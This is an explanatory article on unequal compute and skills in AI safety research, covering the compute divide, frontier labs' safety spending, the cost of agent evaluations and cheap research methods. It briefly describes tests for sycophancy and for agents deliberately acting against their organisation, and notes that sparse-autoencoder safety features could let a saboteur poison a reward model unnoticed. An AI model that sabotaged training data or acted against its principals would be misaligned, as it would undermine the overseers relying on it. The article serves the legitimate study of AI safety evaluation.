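# Unequal Computing Power and Skills in AI Safety Research, and Whether Open Testbeds and Shared Funding Help

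## Who does AI safety research and how unequal their resources are

AI safety research is the study of dangerous or unintended behaviour in AI systems and how to prevent it. Most of it today concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the software agents that developers build with them. The work often requires expensive chips, people who know how to use them, and access to the most capable models. A few companies have far more of all three than the universities, nonprofits and individuals doing the same kind of research.

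Funders and researchers have tried two remedies for unequal resources in AI safety research. Open testbeds are freely available software, tasks, models or recorded results that let others run or reuse safety experiments. Shared funding is money or computing time that one or more funders offer to many research groups through a common selection process. Judging either remedy first requires knowing which resources are unequal and by how much.

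Safety research comes in four main kinds:

- Stress tests are deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave under difficult conditions, in order to learn how safe it is.
- The study of model internals, or interpretability, traces the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour.
- Work on training methods changes how a model learns, so that harmful behaviour becomes less likely.
- Theory uses mathematics and conceptual argument to work out which failures and which safeguards are possible at all.

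Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), employ their own safety teams. Outside researchers also study AI safety, working in academia, for nonprofits or government institutes, or alone.

Outside researchers' work includes checking the laboratories' claims. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued that February. Its reviewers thought that a survey Anthropic cited gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size. They also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A critical reading like this takes expertise but hardly any computing power, while repeating a laboratory's experiments takes more.

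### Compute and access to models

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study AI models. Researchers measure it in chip-hours or money. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they do many calculations at once.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a very large body of data. The cost of training has risen sharply. According to *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 to build its first transformer, the type of model behind today's language models. In 2023, it spent almost $200 million worth of compute on Gemini Ultra.

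Producing an answer with a finished model takes far less computing power than training the model, though the total grows with the number and length of the answers. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model, falls between the two. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for small language models of an older generation. Training one from scratch with an efficient recipe took eight GPUs a full day, while fine-tuning a related model on about 400,000 sentences took one GPU seven minutes.

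This kind of fine-tuning requires a released model. Anyone with the hardware can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run, inspect and alter it. The company behind a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets outsiders send text and read the replies, usually for a fee and on its own terms. Most of the strongest models are closed, so outside researchers who want to study a model's internals have to use an open-weight one, which is often weaker, unless a company makes an exception.

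### Entry, share and gap

People can easily misunderstand each other about whether inequality in AI safety research is growing, because "unequal" can mean several things. Three measures help distinguish these meanings: entry is the number of groups that take part, share is the portion of resources or output that smaller groups have, and gap is how far ahead the best-resourced group is.

Suppose one laboratory has 900 units of compute and nine small groups have 10 units each. Some years later, the laboratory has 2,700 units, and there are fourteen small groups with 20 each.

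| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's compute | 900 | 2,700 |
| Small groups (entry) | 9 | 14 |
| Compute per small group | 10 | 20 |
| Small groups' part of all compute (share) | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Laboratory against one small group (gap) | 90:1 | 135:1 |

Five more groups take part, and each of the original nine can run experiments twice as large as before. A funder who paid for this could fairly call it a success. But the small groups' share of compute has barely risen, because their combined compute grew only slightly faster than the laboratory's, which tripled. A small group that wants to repeat an experiment using a tenth of the laboratory's compute now needs 13.5 times its own supply, up from nine times.

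The gap also depends on which groups are compared. If the small groups could pool all their compute, the laboratory's lead over them would be 10:1 before and about 9.6:1 after, a slight decrease. Whether they can pool it, or at least share what they produce with it, therefore matters a good deal.

### How researchers found the compute divide

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called the gap in compute between large companies and everyone else who does AI research the "compute divide". They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to study whose presence in research had grown after 2012. Deep learning spread quickly after that year's winners of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, showed how well models performed when trained on GPUs.

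Ahmed and Wahed estimated how many AI papers each type of institution would have published after 2012 without the deep learning boom. To account for other changes in computer science, they based the estimate on conferences outside AI, which deep learning had hardly affected. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than estimated, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

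That is good evidence that large firms and elite universities crowded out others, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Ahmed and Wahed compared the vocabulary of papers, not the number of chips each group had, and found that large technology firms wrote more about deep learning than universities of either type did. This fits an advantage in compute, but as Ahmed and Wahed point out, the same firms were also hiring professors away from universities and had large private datasets.

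*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs built about 65% of these compute-intensive models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams were building about 81% of them. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry built 16 on its own and academia built one.

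The decline extends to papers as well as models. Across 25 subfields of machine learning, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers by academic-only teams. For language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. This is a correlation, and words in an abstract are a crude measure of computing power, but the result agrees with the trend in the model counts.

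Besiroglu and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop from 65% to 10%. Academics have less money, and they seldom have dedicated engineers to keep a large cluster of chips running, since a doctoral student often works alone or in a small team. Many industry groups belong to, or have deals with, the companies that rent out computing. They also note that academics often prefer questions that do not need much compute. The drop therefore includes both people who could not afford large models and people who did not want to build them, and the data do not separate the two groups.

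The same researchers also looked at the hardware used for 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with an industry author reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. About 30% of these teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

A survey from the same year complicates the contrast between industry and academia. In July 2021, Lee and colleagues questioned members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a professional body for researchers who work on language and computers, and published the results two years later. Of 312 respondents, 229 estimated how many GPUs they could use, and 62% of those had fewer than eight. Fifteen people (6.6%) had more than 100 each, and together they had 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported. In the year before the survey, 57.4% of participants had been unable to run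 an experiment that mattered to one of their projects because they lacked the compute.

But Lee and colleagues found no evidence that industry as a whole had significantly more compute than academia. Respondents at large companies reported more GPUs than heads of academic groups did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083, against a threshold of 0.005 after correction for multiple comparisons). A very small number of people had enormous resources, while most respondents in every sector had little.

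That null result is weak evidence, because with 229 answers and nearly all the GPUs held by fifteen respondents, a comparison of averages has little chance of finding a real difference. The concentration figure may also be too high, since people who share a cluster may each have reported the whole of it. Still, the survey is compatible with the fivefold difference at NeurIPS. A few very large setups can raise the industry average even if the typical company researcher is about as well equipped as the typical academic, and Besiroglu and colleagues also note that some industry teams have resources similar to those of academics.

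These figures are out of date because the data stop in 2022 or earlier. In a December 2024 brief, Klyman and colleagues estimated that companies had more than 1,000 times as much compute as universities. An academic with any access to GPUs typically had between one and eight, while a researcher in industry might have thousands. Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time was the H100. Among the best-equipped universities, Harvard had bought 384 of them, the University of Texas at Austin 600, and Princeton 300. In the week Princeton announced its purchase, Meta said it would buy 350,000, nearly 1,200 times as many as Princeton.

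The reported gap in computing power rose from a factor of five in 2021 to a factor of 1,000 in 2024, partly because of growth but mostly because the two figures compare different things. The 2021 figure compares the hardware used for individual published papers, while the 2024 figure compares entire companies with entire universities and includes the many chips that companies use to serve customers. An outside researcher faces a gap somewhere between the two, closer to five for an ordinary experiment and closer to 1,000 for work that approaches training a frontier model.

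Companies' computing power has kept growing since 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, puts OpenAI's data-centre capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and reports that the company expects a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent the year before. A university would have had to triple its own spending that year to keep the same ratio to OpenAI's. There seems to be no comparable count of university chips for 2026, so the current size of the gap is a guess, but it probably has not narrowed since 2024.

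### How much compute frontier laboratories give to safety

These studies do not separate safety work from other AI research. A company with a thousand times as many chips as a university might use very few of them for safety, and outside researchers would then be less far behind in safety research than the totals suggest.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways, within four years, of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said in its announcement, reprinted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work.

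OpenAI pledged only a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power then grew about threefold a year until 2025. After two years at that rate, the pledged amount would have been a little over 2% of the total. Quartz reported that, according to one person familiar with the matter, OpenAI had never settled whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

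About half a dozen people who knew the team's workings told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never honoured its 20% compute commitment. They said the leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and that the team's total budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. The New Yorker later reported that the team received around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The exact percentage remains uncertain because Fortune's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not immediately answer Quartz's request for comment, but the accounts agree that it was a small fraction of the pledge.

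In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that laboratories publish how they divide their compute, and it included a limited measurement of its own. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

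Anthropic calls the numbers conservative because it counted as capability work anything that advanced safety and capability equally. It also acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Business Today repeats this caveat in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The labels separating safety from capability work were best-effort, and the data cover a single week, which is too short to show a trend. Nobody outside the company has yet publicly confirmed the figure.

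A figure of 5% for safety research's share of compute also circulates, but it was assumed rather than measured. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory that divides its compute among research on stronger models, safety research and customers. The model starts from a split of 50%, 5% and 45%, which Gan lists as assumptions.

Gan's 5% is a share of all compute, including what customers use, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute only. As a share of research compute, Gan's assumption becomes 5 parts in 55, or about 9%, which is one and a half times the figure Anthropic reported.

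Publications offer another way to estimate a laboratory's effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis of company publications, found a robust downward trend in the share of Anthropic's publications that concern safety. According to the analysis, the true share may not have changed, and the product side of the company may simply have begun to publish more. Publications also reveal little about how many chips the research used, since a long theoretical paper may need none.

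Spending on safety research would be the most useful measure for comparison with outside groups. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing does not disclose this figure, according to The Indian Express (*$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). Anthropic does acknowledge in the prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

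A rough estimate is still possible. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in that period went to uses other than serving paying customers, which include free users and internal use as well as research. If research took half of the total, a cautious assumption, and the sample week in July was typical, then 6% of that half is about $270 million in six months. This estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Even the low end, about $135 million, would be more than half of the compute bill for Gemini Ultra, a sum that Klyman and colleagues compare to a university's annual operating budget.

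## What a stress test costs in computing

A frontier laboratory may use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute a year on safety research, but a single stress test costs far less because it usually runs a finished model rather than training one. A test of a few hundred short questions can cost a dollar or two. A thorough test of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

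### The parts of the bill

Companies usually sell access to closed models by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. They charge several times as much for the tokens a model writes (output) as for the tokens it reads (input).

Two more terms matter for agents. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The cost of a test is then roughly:

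> models × tasks × scaffolds × repeats × (tokens per rollout × price per token + grading per rollout) + chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Grading means deciding whether a rollout went well or badly, which researchers often have another model do. The last term is the cost of renting computers by the hour, which is small unless the tested agent trains models. The first four factors multiply, so a group that adds a second scaffold and runs everything three times instead of once pays six times as much.

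The simplest safety tests use no scaffold and need only one short answer per question. One such test measures sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), GPT-4o graded 200 answers from this test for 26 cents, using about 500 tokens for each.

Simulating a user can cost more than running the models being tested. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes a test in which one model simulates a user who argues with the tested model over five turns. Running 228 conversations with each of 13 models cost an estimated $341 in total. The simulated user accounted for 67% of that, the tested models for 29%, and the judge for 4%. The simulated user was expensive because it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which had to process the growing conversation again at every turn.

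Rented machines are often a small part of the cost too. The experiments for *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of several agents working together, cost $7,973.81, including runs that did not make it into the paper. Fees to OpenAI, Anthropic and Together AI made up 96% of the total, and the rented machines, none of which had a GPU, cost $294. For one coding task, a run of 50 samples cost $40.76 on average, or about 82 cents a sample.

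### How agents multiply the cost

At each turn, an agent's model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes its next step. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 20 turns reads 210,000 tokens, and one that takes 50 turns reads about 1.3 million. That is about six times as much input for two and a half times as many turns. Model providers often charge less for text that the model has already read, which reduces the added cost but doesn't eliminate it.

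*Risky-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents do unsafe things while helping people with everyday tasks. Each of its seven agents made about 1,000 attempts, averaging 20 turns. One attempt took about 100,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, roughly 300 times what GPT-4o needed to grade one answer about sycophancy. The paper reports a total cost of about $1,500, but multiplying its token counts by its prices gives about $2,400, so the reported figure is probably too low.

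Automated audits involve still more models. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a free tool for finding misbehaviour, an AI agent plays out scenarios with the model under test. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, or 1,554 conversations in a single pass. An audit with Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* uses three models (an auditor, a target and a judge), and the researcher chooses and pays for all of them. In the documentation's example, the target is a small, cheap model and the other two are larger.

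Researchers who want to know why an agent behaves as it does also have to vary its design. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports five runs of each of 432 agent configurations, on tasks such as predicting how RNA folds. The average run cost between 11 and 42 cents, depending on the task, so 2,160 runs at those prices come to between $230 and $920.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of what agent tests cost. The project, known as HAL, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks covered coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service.

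| HAL | |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 21,730 |
| Tokens per rollout, on average | about 115,000 |
| Cost per million tokens, on average | about $16 |
| Cost per rollout | about $1.84 |
| Cost per pair of model and benchmark | about $494 |
| Total cost | about $40,000 |
| Total cost with eight repeats | about $320,000 |

The averages are based on the number of rollouts, the total cost, and the 2.5 billion logged tokens that Kapoor and colleagues report. The $494 usually covers more than one run, because the team tried several scaffolds and reasoning settings. An independent reproduction by the researcher Franck Ndzomga cost $46,000 for 242 runs, or $190 each.

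Costs varied widely around these averages. An evaluation cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest benchmark, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate real websites. Model prices differed even more. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

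Scaffolds also affect cost, though by less than the best-known HAL example suggests. On Online Mind2Web, one scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171 and another with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, for nearly the same accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this ninefold difference to the scaffold, but the model changed too. Spending more on reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy, which was equal or lower at the higher reasoning setting in 21 of 36 comparisons.

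HAL's $40,000 paid for a single run of most configurations. One run is a weak basis for judging an agent, since the same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, gives an example in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face. On one customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed in all eight runs. Running all of HAL eight times would cost about $320,000.

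Running a test eight times costs eight times as much but reduces the random error in the average result only by a factor of about 2.8, because that error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Repeats also don't reduce errors from choosing too few tasks or the wrong ones.

Mistakes add to the cost. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had already paid for after discovering that one scaffold for an airline benchmark contained examples from the test. A group with $40,000 can absorb such a loss more easily than one that has saved up for a single run.

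### When the agent trains models or repeats research

Some benchmarks measure whether an agent can do AI research. Safety researchers follow them because an AI that could do this well might speed up AI development so much that people couldn't keep up with checking it. These benchmarks use more expensive procedures than HAL does, and for some of them chip-hours are a large part of the cost.

PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. According to the Hugging Face article, one evaluation of one agent costs about $9,500:

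- The agent, built on OpenAI's o1 model, uses about $400 worth of tokens per paper, or $8,000 in all.
- Grading costs $66 per paper with a cheap judge, or $1,320 in all, because the judge has to check each attempt against a long list of criteria.
- The agent works for 12 hours per paper on one GPU, which adds about $360 at $1.50 an hour.

A stronger judge would have cost about $830 per paper, so grading would have cost twice as much as the work it graded. OpenAI also built a cheaper version of PaperBench for groups that cannot afford the full one. It costs about $4,200 but does not run the agent's code, so it does not test whether the replication worked.

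In MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 past data-science competitions and has 24 hours on a GPU for each. One run therefore takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which cost $2,700, excluding tokens. With o1-preview, the tokens cost about as much again, bringing the total to roughly $5,500. At that price, comparing six models with three runs each would cost nearly $100,000.

Some tests of this type cost less. METR's RE-Bench gives an agent eight hours and one to six powerful GPUs in each of seven research environments. The GPU time for one pass through all seven costs $140 to $840.

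### How token budgets change the result

Researchers have to decide when to stop an agent that has not finished. Stopping early saves money, but it can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how models' success at hacking tasks changes with the number of tokens they can use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that models were given up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

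The average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. An attempt that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million, under a tenth of HAL's average. This is probably because a long attempt consists mostly of rereading earlier text, which providers charge less for.

AISI later used these results to estimate the longest tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models could reliably do hacking tasks of about 2 hours with up to 2.5 million tokens, and of about 14 hours with up to 50 million. AISI also found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. Even at $1.20 per million, each billion tokens would add $1,200 to one attempt.

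Hacking is a favourable case, because an agent can test whether its attack worked and try again. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied other kinds of work for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on 398 tasks from five benchmarks, five times with feedback on whether an answer was right and five times without. The 23,880 rollouts, more than in HAL, had limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens.

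| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

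Only HealthBench gives good evidence that extra tokens can be useless, since a budget more than 600 times as large hardly changed the score. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large and the increase was less than twofold. AISI found a gain of about 25% on software tasks when it compared 1 million tokens with 10 million. The mathematics result is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

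Other groups have found less benefit from larger budgets. In a joint exercise reported in January 2026 by an international network of government AI institutes, a much larger budget brought one model only a negligible improvement on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports gains from larger budgets on Cybench, though very uneven ones. On a test of defensive security work, larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement, often because the agent had already missed the key clue and kept searching in the wrong place.

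These findings are compatible with AISI's, because newer models make better use of long attempts than older ones, and long attempts help more on some tasks than on others. But a small group cannot know in advance how much its model and task will benefit from them. A common solution is to keep raising the computing budget until the score stops improving. METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring model ability that this fails if the score never levels off. Even where it works, a group has to complete the larger runs before it can learn that smaller ones would have been enough.

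This practice also makes costs hard to compare. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR what its tests of software agents cost, METR said there was no simple answer because it runs each model until performance levels off, whatever the cost, to measure the best the model can do.

### Why rare failures are expensive to rule out

A single run can reveal a failure, but showing that failures are rare takes many runs. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of all runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a researcher needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes about 3/p runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

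Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a single failure. If one run does fail, the researcher needs about 4,700 runs in total to make the same claim. The cost depends on the type of test:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | At 82 cents a run (ORBIT's coding task) | At $1.84 (HAL's average) | At $10 (AISI's hacking tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
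| 1 in 100 | 300 | $245 | $550 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $2,450 | $5,500 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $24,500 | $55,000 | $300,000 |

These prices only illustrate the scale, since HAL measured capability, not misbehaviour, and they apply to one model with one scaffold. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that does a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day, so developers of widely used products have reason to care about the bottom row.

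The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and both conditions are hard to meet. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests for agentic misalignment, in which an agent deliberately acts against the organisation it works for. It has 35 scenarios and collects 25 responses to each, or 875 per model. If a model behaved well in all 875, the formula would put its failure rate below about 1 in 290. But if failure depends mainly on the scenario, the effective sample size is only 35, and the test can only rule out a failure rate above about 8%. Writing new scenarios would help more than collecting more responses to the old ones, but it takes more human work.

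Researchers need fewer runs if they make failures more likely. They can put the model in a situation likely to provoke misbehavior, as AM-Bench does, or have an auditor such as Petri search for one. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the situation was chosen to provoke it.

### How far researchers can shrink a test

Fixed-question tests contain a lot of repetition. HELM, a large Stanford benchmark for language models, cost about $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022. Perlitz and colleagues later showed that a version using 100 to 200 times less compute, which at that rate would have cost $500 to $1,000, ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another team cut a well-known exam for language models from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. Such cuts work because most questions are easy for all the models or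 hard for all of them, so only a small number help rank them.

Agent tests offer much smaller savings. Ndzomga kept only the tasks on which 30% to 70% of past attempts had succeeded, which cut costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking. Each remaining task still needs a full rollout, and results vary between attempts. With the same savings, eight repeats of HAL would cost about $90,000 to $160,000. The Hugging Face article lists no general method for shrinking tests in which the agent trains models.

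Safety research benefits less from these methods than one would expect from the figures. A shortened test may rank models correctly but misestimate their absolute failure rates, which often matter more for safety than the ranking. Ndzomga's method discards tasks that nearly every attempt passes, which are the tasks where rare failures would occur. A test shortened this way could therefore miss the behaviour that a stress test is meant to find.

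Researchers can also avoid repeating each other's runs if they publish their results in a common format. Alternatively, they can run the experiment on a much smaller model.

### Falling prices and rising costs

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark scores with AI prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms accounted for roughly a factor of 3, and the rest came from cheaper hardware and competition between companies.

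Over the same period, the price of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. These models are larger and write much more text before answering. If both trends applied to HAL, repeating its original study a year later with models of the same ability would cost $4,000 to $8,000. An equivalent study of the newest models would cost $120,000 to $720,000.

That projection is only an illustration, since the data come from fixed questions in science and mathematics and a small number of software results. The 5-to-10 figure also applies only to the models that offered the best value at the time, and prices across all models fell only about half as fast. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gave a much wider range, with prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues get lower figures partly because they count the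 cost of a whole benchmark, and a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many more tokens.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, found a more reassuring trend in METR's data. The cost of using an AI for a task, relative to what a person would charge for the same work, has not risen from one leading model to the next. That is good news for a company deciding whether to automate a job. But a safety researcher has to pay the full cost of running the AI, which rises as models take on longer tasks, even if the human cost rises just as fast.

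These two price trends make it cheaper each year for an outside group to study a behaviour already present in last year's models, but more expensive to test the newest model when it comes out. Cottier argues that delays in studying new abilities matter for safety, because a new ability soon becomes cheap enough for many people to use. He estimates that examining new abilities thoroughly and on time would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

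### Whether outside researchers are being priced out

The EvalEval researchers conclude in the Hugging Face article that many evaluators "are already priced out", including academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists. If the researchers are right, companies will increasingly be the only ones able to test their own models properly.

Their evidence is mainly a list of prices, without a count of evaluators who gave up a test or what their budgets were. In one concrete case, HAL's academic-led team dropped a $20,000 run, though it could afford all the others with help from several funders and credits from OpenAI. The claim looks too broad to apply to government institutes, since AISI made nearly 24,000 attempts in a single study, with unusually generous token limits.

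Almost all the prices come from tests of what models can do, such as writing software or replicating papers. HAL did not even include a cybersecurity benchmark, which would have been the closest to safety work. Published costs for safety tests are harder to find, and most of them are much lower:

| Safety test | What the cost covers | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy* | 13 models | $341 |
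| *Risky-Bench* | 7 agents | $1,500 (about $2,400 from its token counts) |
| *ORBIT* | all experiments for the paper | $7,974 |
| AISI's hacking tasks | one attempt | $10 on average, under $60 at most |

A university group could probably find a few hundred or a few thousand dollars for one of the first three, but the hacking tests would be harder to fund. McFadyen and colleagues used data from 71 hacking tasks with five attempts each. At $10 an attempt, that would come to about $3,550 per model. Testing ten models would cost $35,500, nearly as much as HAL, and new models would soon need testing.

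Some groups have found cheaper ways to run their tests. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of how well agents adapt to news events, describes running the most expensive models through coding subscriptions of about $220 a month. Paying by the token could have cost around ten times as much. Subscriptions are an unreliable solution, because a company can change the limits at any time and may not allow the control over settings that a careful experiment needs.

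The prices support a narrower claim than the article's. Outside researchers can afford to run many tests of how models misbehave at least once, on a moderate number of scenarios. They have more trouble paying for long agent tasks on the newest models, enough repeats to make the results reliable, and the thousands of runs needed to rule out a rare failure. Even this may be too optimistic, because the figures come from published papers and leave out any group that worked out the cost of a study and gave up.

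## Which safety research can be done on a small budget

Much safety research does not involve running agents. Researchers can prove a theorem, examine the internals of a small open-weight model, or retrain one, often for less than $1,000 in computing. If such work could answer most of the important questions, a lack of compute would not limit outside researchers much.

Papers that report their compute usually give chip-hours but no price. The dollar figures below assume $1.50 per chip-hour, the rate in the PaperBench estimate. They are rough because prices depend on the chip. For example, consumer graphics cards usually rent for less than data-centre chips.

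### Theory and toy models

Theory needs the least computing. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used a short proof to help work out how to teach models to refuse harmful requests while changing their other behaviour as little as possible.

Suppose a model gives response y to a prompt with probability p(y), and a filter accepts only safe responses. If a fraction α of the model's responses pass the filter, the accepted ones follow the distribution p⁺(y) = p(y)/α. Let r be any distribution of safe responses that a researcher could train the model to imitate, such as the responses of a larger model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, then splits into two terms:

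> KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term does not depend on r, and the second is zero only if r equals p⁺. The safe responses closest to the model's existing behaviour are therefore the ones it already gives.

The proof needs no computing power and holds for a model of any size. Experiments were still needed to show that training on these responses produces a better model, because a small KL divergence does not guarantee good performance.

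Theorists often test their ideas on toy models, artificial networks so simple that the researcher knows in advance what a method should find. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines a mathematical theory with such experiments. Training and evaluating one toy model took about 30 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, which costs less than a dollar in computing.

### Looking inside small models and retraining them

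A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as an insult or a refusal.

In the version that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gemma Scope*, the SAE turns activations x into features f, and then uses f to produce a reconstruction x̂ of the original. Training minimises

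> ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features. A higher λ gives a simpler description that is less faithful to the model.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and so influence what it learns. They built two reward models from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and trained them on about 102,000 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labelled. They then looked for the features, among the SAE's 16,384, that differed most between the better and worse answers. GPT-4o rated how relevant these were to safety, and the researchers kept 32.

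To find out whether the features mattered, they used them to pick the pairs that taught the most about safety, swapped the labels on those pairs and trained the reward model again. The table gives the smaller model's scores on a standard test after they had swapped 5% of the labels:

| How the researchers chose the labels to swap | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
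| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the SAE's safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Only the SAE-based choice damaged safety while leaving chat intact. This is good evidence that the features track safety, but it also means a saboteur could use them to corrupt a reward model without a noticeable drop in general quality.

Shi and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the 4% of pairs that looked worst for safety. That raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. These gains are less convincing, because removing pairs at random gave the smaller model scores between 91.2 and 93.0, depending on how many pairs were removed.

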